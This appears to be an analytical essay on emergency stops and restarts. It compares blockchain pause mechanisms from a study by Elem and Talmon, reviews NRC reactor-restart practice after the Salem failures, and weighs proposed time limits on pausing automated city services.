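Elem and Talmon classify emergency stops on blockchains by scope and authority. The scope can be a whole network, one asset, one protocol (such as Balancer), one module (a single function of a protocol, such as new loans) or individual accounts. The authority can be a set of key holders, a council with a limited mandate or a community vote. The Balancer theft alone led to emergency stops of a network (Berachain), certain assets on Gnosis Chain and individual accounts on Sonic.

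The scheme also applies outside blockchains. Salem's operators could shut down the whole reactor with a switch, while the pilots of flight 1829 could disable one module of the flight controls.

Authority is harder to classify than scope. The exchange Bybit listed VeChain among the blockchains with hidden powers to freeze funds. VeChain replied that its validators enforce a blocklist approved by a community vote in 2019, and that no single administrator controls it. Elem and Talmon also classify validators inconsistently, counting those who halted BNB Chain and Berachain as key holders but those who froze the thieves' accounts on Sui as a council.

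### What 52 interventions can show

The study covers 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026. Ten were economic collapses that no pause could have prevented, such as that of the Terra currency, and they account for $61.8 billion of losses. Another 94 were mostly frauds and other cases where intervention was not technically possible. The remaining 601 were technical attacks that somebody could in principle have interrupted, and their losses came to $9.6 billion. People used emergency powers in 130 of these, which make up 22% of the attacks but 78% of the losses, so people seem to intervene mainly when a lot of money is at stake.

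Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and outcome of 52 interventions.

| Authority | Cases | Median time to containment | Average success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The order of the times is plausible because each extra person who has to agree adds delay. However, people can only start to respond once somebody notices the attack. Nobody noticed the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 for six days, and a faster pause would not have shortened that delay. Councils can also take longer than the median. The theft from Radiant Capital in October 2024 began at 15:46 UTC, and its council had paused the service on all the affected blockchains by 17:40, almost two hours later.

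Votes have the highest average success rate, 87.8%, but this is weak evidence that they contain attacks best, because it averages only five scores: 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66. In two of the five cases, on Gnosis Chain and Sui, validators had frozen the money before the vote that returned it. Sui's score of 73% is close to the share of the loss that the validators had already frozen, $162 million of about $220 million. In a third case, the lending service MakerDAO voted to restrict a module after the token USDC lost its fixed value of one dollar in March 2023, not after a theft.

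Votes and key holders also serve different purposes. Key holders respond while the thief is still taking money, and often act too late. A community usually votes on returning money only if it can still be recovered, so hopeless cases rarely come to a vote. Elem and Talmon accept that the figure for votes mostly measures recovery and legitimacy, not how well votes contain an attack.

The difference between councils and key holders is also uncertain. Changing two of the nine council cases from complete success to complete failure would lower the councils' average by 22 points, more than the 16-point difference. Elem and Talmon list the Poly Network theft of 2021, after which the thief returned $611 million, as an example of council action. If it is one of the nine cases, it makes up more than two thirds of the total value that councils protected.

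Stops limited to accounts or modules saved 43.5% on average, compared with 40.4% for stops of whole protocols or networks, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 114. Median success was only 25.8% for narrow stops and 10.0% for broad ones, so a few very successful cases raise both averages. The differences in average savings and median time are too small to show that narrow stops work better, but if they work about as well, they are preferable because they disturb fewer people.

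### The cost of 45 minutes

Elem and Talmon also propose a formula for choosing between mechanisms. The expected cost of a mechanism is

C + Σ P(h) × (T × D(h) + B),

where the sum runs over the types of incident h. P(h) is the probability of an incident, D(h) is the damage it does per minute, and T is the number of minutes the mechanism needs to contain it. B is the disruption that the stop causes. C is the cost of distrust, which the protocol bears even if nobody ever uses the power, because some people will avoid a service that others can interrupt.

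Suppose there is one type of incident, with a 5% chance of occurring each year. It does $1 million of damage a minute, and stopping it causes $10 million of disruption. Leaving out distrust, key holders who need 30 minutes have an expected yearly cost of

0.05 × (30 × $1 million + $10 million) = $2.0 million.

A council that needs 75 minutes costs

0.05 × (75 × $1 million + $10 million) = $4.25 million.

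The council is therefore the better choice only if distrust of the key holders costs at least $2.25 million a year more than distrust of the council.

The example also shows a weakness of the formula, which sets no upper limit on the damage. By the formula, a seven-day vote would allow about $10 billion of damage, more than all 601 technical attacks caused together. If the protocol holds only $50 million, the thief has everything after 50 minutes. The council's expected cost then falls to $3.0 million, and the key holders' advantage shrinks to $1.0 million. Neither group would act in time to stop an attack as fast as the 12-minute theft from Drift, so the key holders' speed would give them no advantage.

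The estimate also leaves out false alarms. If key holders, who need less agreement, made one needless stop every four years that a council would have avoided, at $10 million per stop, this would cost an average of $2.5 million a year. That is more than the $2.25 million a year that their speed saves.

The formula counts the disruption B only once, however long the pause lasts. Elem and Talmon defend this by pointing out that multiplying B by the response time would make a three-day vote seem 144 times as disruptive as a 30-minute decision. They are right about response time, because the service is still running while people decide, but the length of the pause is a separate quantity. If every day after the first costs $1 million, a 30-day pause costs $29 million more than a one-day pause, almost as much as the theft that the key holders failed to prevent.

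The model assumes that the probability of an incident does not depend on the mechanism, although an emergency power can itself be the means of attack, as it was at Drift. It also leaves out negotiation and police work, which Elem and Talmon acknowledge sometimes determine how much money is recovered.

The cost of distrust is the hardest quantity to estimate. Elem and Talmon calculate it as the protocol's market value times a discount, adjusted for what people write about interventions. Their software rated 271 posts on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was +0.028, which would reduce the cost by less than 3%. For a protocol worth $1 billion, the $2.25 million in the example is 0.225% of its value, and it seems unlikely that anyone could measure an effect that small from forum posts. The formula can still show how large the cost would have to be to change the decision, and Elem and Talmon recommend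 treating such quantities as aids to thinking.

### Stopping alone, restarting together

Stopping a system faster helps little if it restarts with the same fault. One operator can trip a reactor by hand, but American guidance requires more agreement before a restart. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* describes good practice after an unplanned trip, in which a review team should find and correct the cause, then confirm that the major safety systems responded correctly and that the review has not uncovered a new safety concern. The team leader and a second person with engineering training must both agree to restart. If either refuses, the reactor stays shut down until a committee has reviewed the case.

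This asymmetry makes sense because a needless reactor trip is much less dangerous than a restart with a hidden fault. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) applies the same reasoning to false alarms. Tests at Salem showed that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could light a trip alarm without triggering a trip. An operator who relied on that alarm alone might shut down the reactor after the problem had passed. NRC staff expected such shutdowns to happen about as often as trips caused by faults in the trip system, and considered them acceptable.

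A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers ask the same wrong question. After the first Salem failure, the utility mainly investigated why the operators had tripped the reactor, and a second person reading the same account could easily have missed the breaker failure too. Requiring reviewers to check how each major safety system responded probably helps more than requiring a second signature.

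At Salem, the NRC accepted a procedure in which the operations manager makes the final decision based on the senior shift supervisor's report, without insisting on two signatures. Another department reviews every trip, and a committee reviews the investigation if the cause remains uncertain or a system may not have worked properly.

Stopping should sometimes be harder than restarting. Reducing emergency cooling, as at Three Mile Island, or switching off an aircraft's stall protection can be disastrous, so a crew should need better evidence to stop such protection than to restore it. Designers should compare the harm of a wrong stop with that of a wrong restart. If both are serious, as with a cancer treatment machine in the middle of a session, they need a safer intermediate state before deciding how many people must agree.

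### How long a pause may last

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes limiting how long city services can be paused according to who orders the pause. The proposal covers automated electricity distribution, heating in public buildings and traffic lights. An engineer on duty could stop the automation for up to 4 hours if there were immediate danger. A city official could pause it for up to 72 hours if measurements of fairness, accessibility or service quality passed an agreed limit. A civic board that included community representatives could pause it for up to 30 days for serious or persistent harm. Any resident could ask for a pause, but only the official or the board could order one of the two longer kinds.

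The short pause can give the next authority time to decide whether a longer one is necessary, but only if that authority is available. If an engineer stops a system at 2 am and the responsible official starts work at 9, the 4-hour pause expires at 6 and the automation resumes before the official has seen the case. Mushkani sets no rule for renewing a hold, so the same problem could arise after 30 days if the fault remains.

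Long pauses are easier to justify if the fallback works well. Mushkani would let people switch only to fallbacks that engineers had tested in advance. For traffic lights, the fallback is a fixed schedule with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. In a simulation, it reduced the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds but raised the average vehicle delay from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. A city could tolerate that delay for a month, whereas a company that stopped all its payments for that long could ruin its suppliers.

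The simulations used invented data and compared the automatic controls with the fallbacks. They did not test whether people would order the right pauses or whether 4 hours, 72 hours and 30 days are suitable limits. Mushkani also warns that people might use overrides strategically. For example, shop owners on a busy road might request a pause because they dislike a traffic scheme that is working well.

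Some researchers think the automation should resume by itself. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change that ends after a set time or event. In one example, a driver stops an automatic parking system while a group of small children walks past, and the car then continues without anyone having to remember to switch the system back on.

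This is convenient when the danger passes by itself and the car can detect that it has. It would be a bad rule for a reactor with faulty breakers, because waiting four hours does not repair them. When the system itself is faulty, the pause should end once somebody has repaired the fault or put another safeguard in place, as on Gnosis Chain, where the bridge reopened after the validators had frozen the thief's tokens. A time limit is then most useful as a deadline for a decision, with the system staying in its fallback until someone makes it.

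### When restarting is expensive

Strict restart rules make every stop more expensive, which can discourage people from stopping at all. Let q be the probability that an alarm is genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine alarm, and R the cost of a stop, including lost output and the checks before restarting. Stopping is worthwhile if

qH > R.

If H is $100 million and R is $1 million, an operator should stop whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. If a longer review raises R to $5 million, the threshold rises to 5%. The operator may wait for more certainty if her employer would blame her for a needless $5 million shutdown.

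Restarting a reactor can require extensive checks, as it did at Salem. The manufacturer tested each new undervoltage device 25 times, and the utility tested it ten more times after installation, with half an hour between tests. NRC staff wanted the utility to reject any device that failed once. They also required extra training and a clean breaker room. On 28 March, a month after the second failure, the reactor was still shut down. An ordinary trip requires less work, but an operator can't always tell beforehand whether a trip will be ordinary.

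The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time, for starting the reactor with broken safety equipment. Such a fine encourages a utility to review a shutdown carefully before restarting. It gives nobody a reason to stop sooner, and may make operators more reluctant to stop if they expect a long investigation.

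The cases contain little direct evidence that restart costs deter people from stopping. Salem's operators hesitated because they distrusted their alarms. The closest example is MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, which would have closed the whole service and returned customers' collateral. Elem and Talmon write that no major protocol has carried out such a shutdown by vote during a crisis. MakerDAO, now called Sky, has since abandoned the mechanism. Elem and Talmon mention the danger of someone triggering it maliciously and the enormous work of unwinding everyone's positions.

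A partial restart, which restricts only some accounts, can reduce disruption. In December 2025, someone created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain and extracted about $3.9 million. Validators halted the whole network, but the recovery plan did not reverse everyone's transactions. It restricted 1,060 accounts, less than 0.01% of the total, and preserved other users' legitimate activity. This approach requires investigators to know which accounts to isolate, and if they miss one, the attacker gets another chance.

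Employers can also protect people who stop a system in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false. The restart review would then focus on the equipment, and operators would have less reason to wait until they are certain before stopping the system. That protection should not cover someone who repeatedly ignores clear evidence that an alarm is false, or needless stops will continue indefinitely.

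### Failures and the designs that address them

Most remedies for a failure of oversight introduce another risk:

- At Browns Ferry, manual and automatic shutdown orders depended on the same blocked plumbing. A separate route for the manual order can get around a fault in the automatic one, as the hand switch's extra coil did at Salem, but workers have to maintain and test it, and they may neglect a route they rarely use.
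- On flight 1829, two wrong sensors outvoted a correct one. Software can compare them with a different kind of measurement, such as the load on the wings. If that measurement is wrong, the software may reject good sensors and remove protection the crew needs.
- The Lufthansa crew needed almost an hour to find the right switch. A procedure that disables the protection without a full diagnosis is much faster, but a crew that misreads the situation could use it when the protection is working correctly.
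- Balancer's power to pause its older pools had expired. Renewable pause powers would prevent this, at the price of leaving a key for thieves to steal or managers to misuse.
- Some thefts finish before anyone can react. Checks before execution or compulsory waiting periods can stop them, but they can also block or delay honest customers in an emergency.
- The attackers at Drift tricked council members into signing away control. Limiting emergency powers to a pause would reduce the damage from such a trick, but urgent repairs would then have to wait for a slower procedure, as at Compound.
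- Three language models can agree on a wrong answer, which then never reaches a reviewer. Letting the people affected object brings in new evidence. It also lets people with money at stake delay correct decisions.
- Reviewers with unlimited freedom sometimes replace correct decisions with wrong ones. Requiring proof of a violation protects the correct decisions, but leaves in place any error that breaks no written rule.
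- Waymo's cars sent more requests than its staff could answer. Answering similar requests together shortens the queue, though one careless answer can then send many cars the wrong way.
- Salem's utility restarted the reactor without noticing that its automatic shutdown had failed. A thorough review before each restart would have exposed the fault, but if every review takes days, operators may hesitate before the next stop.
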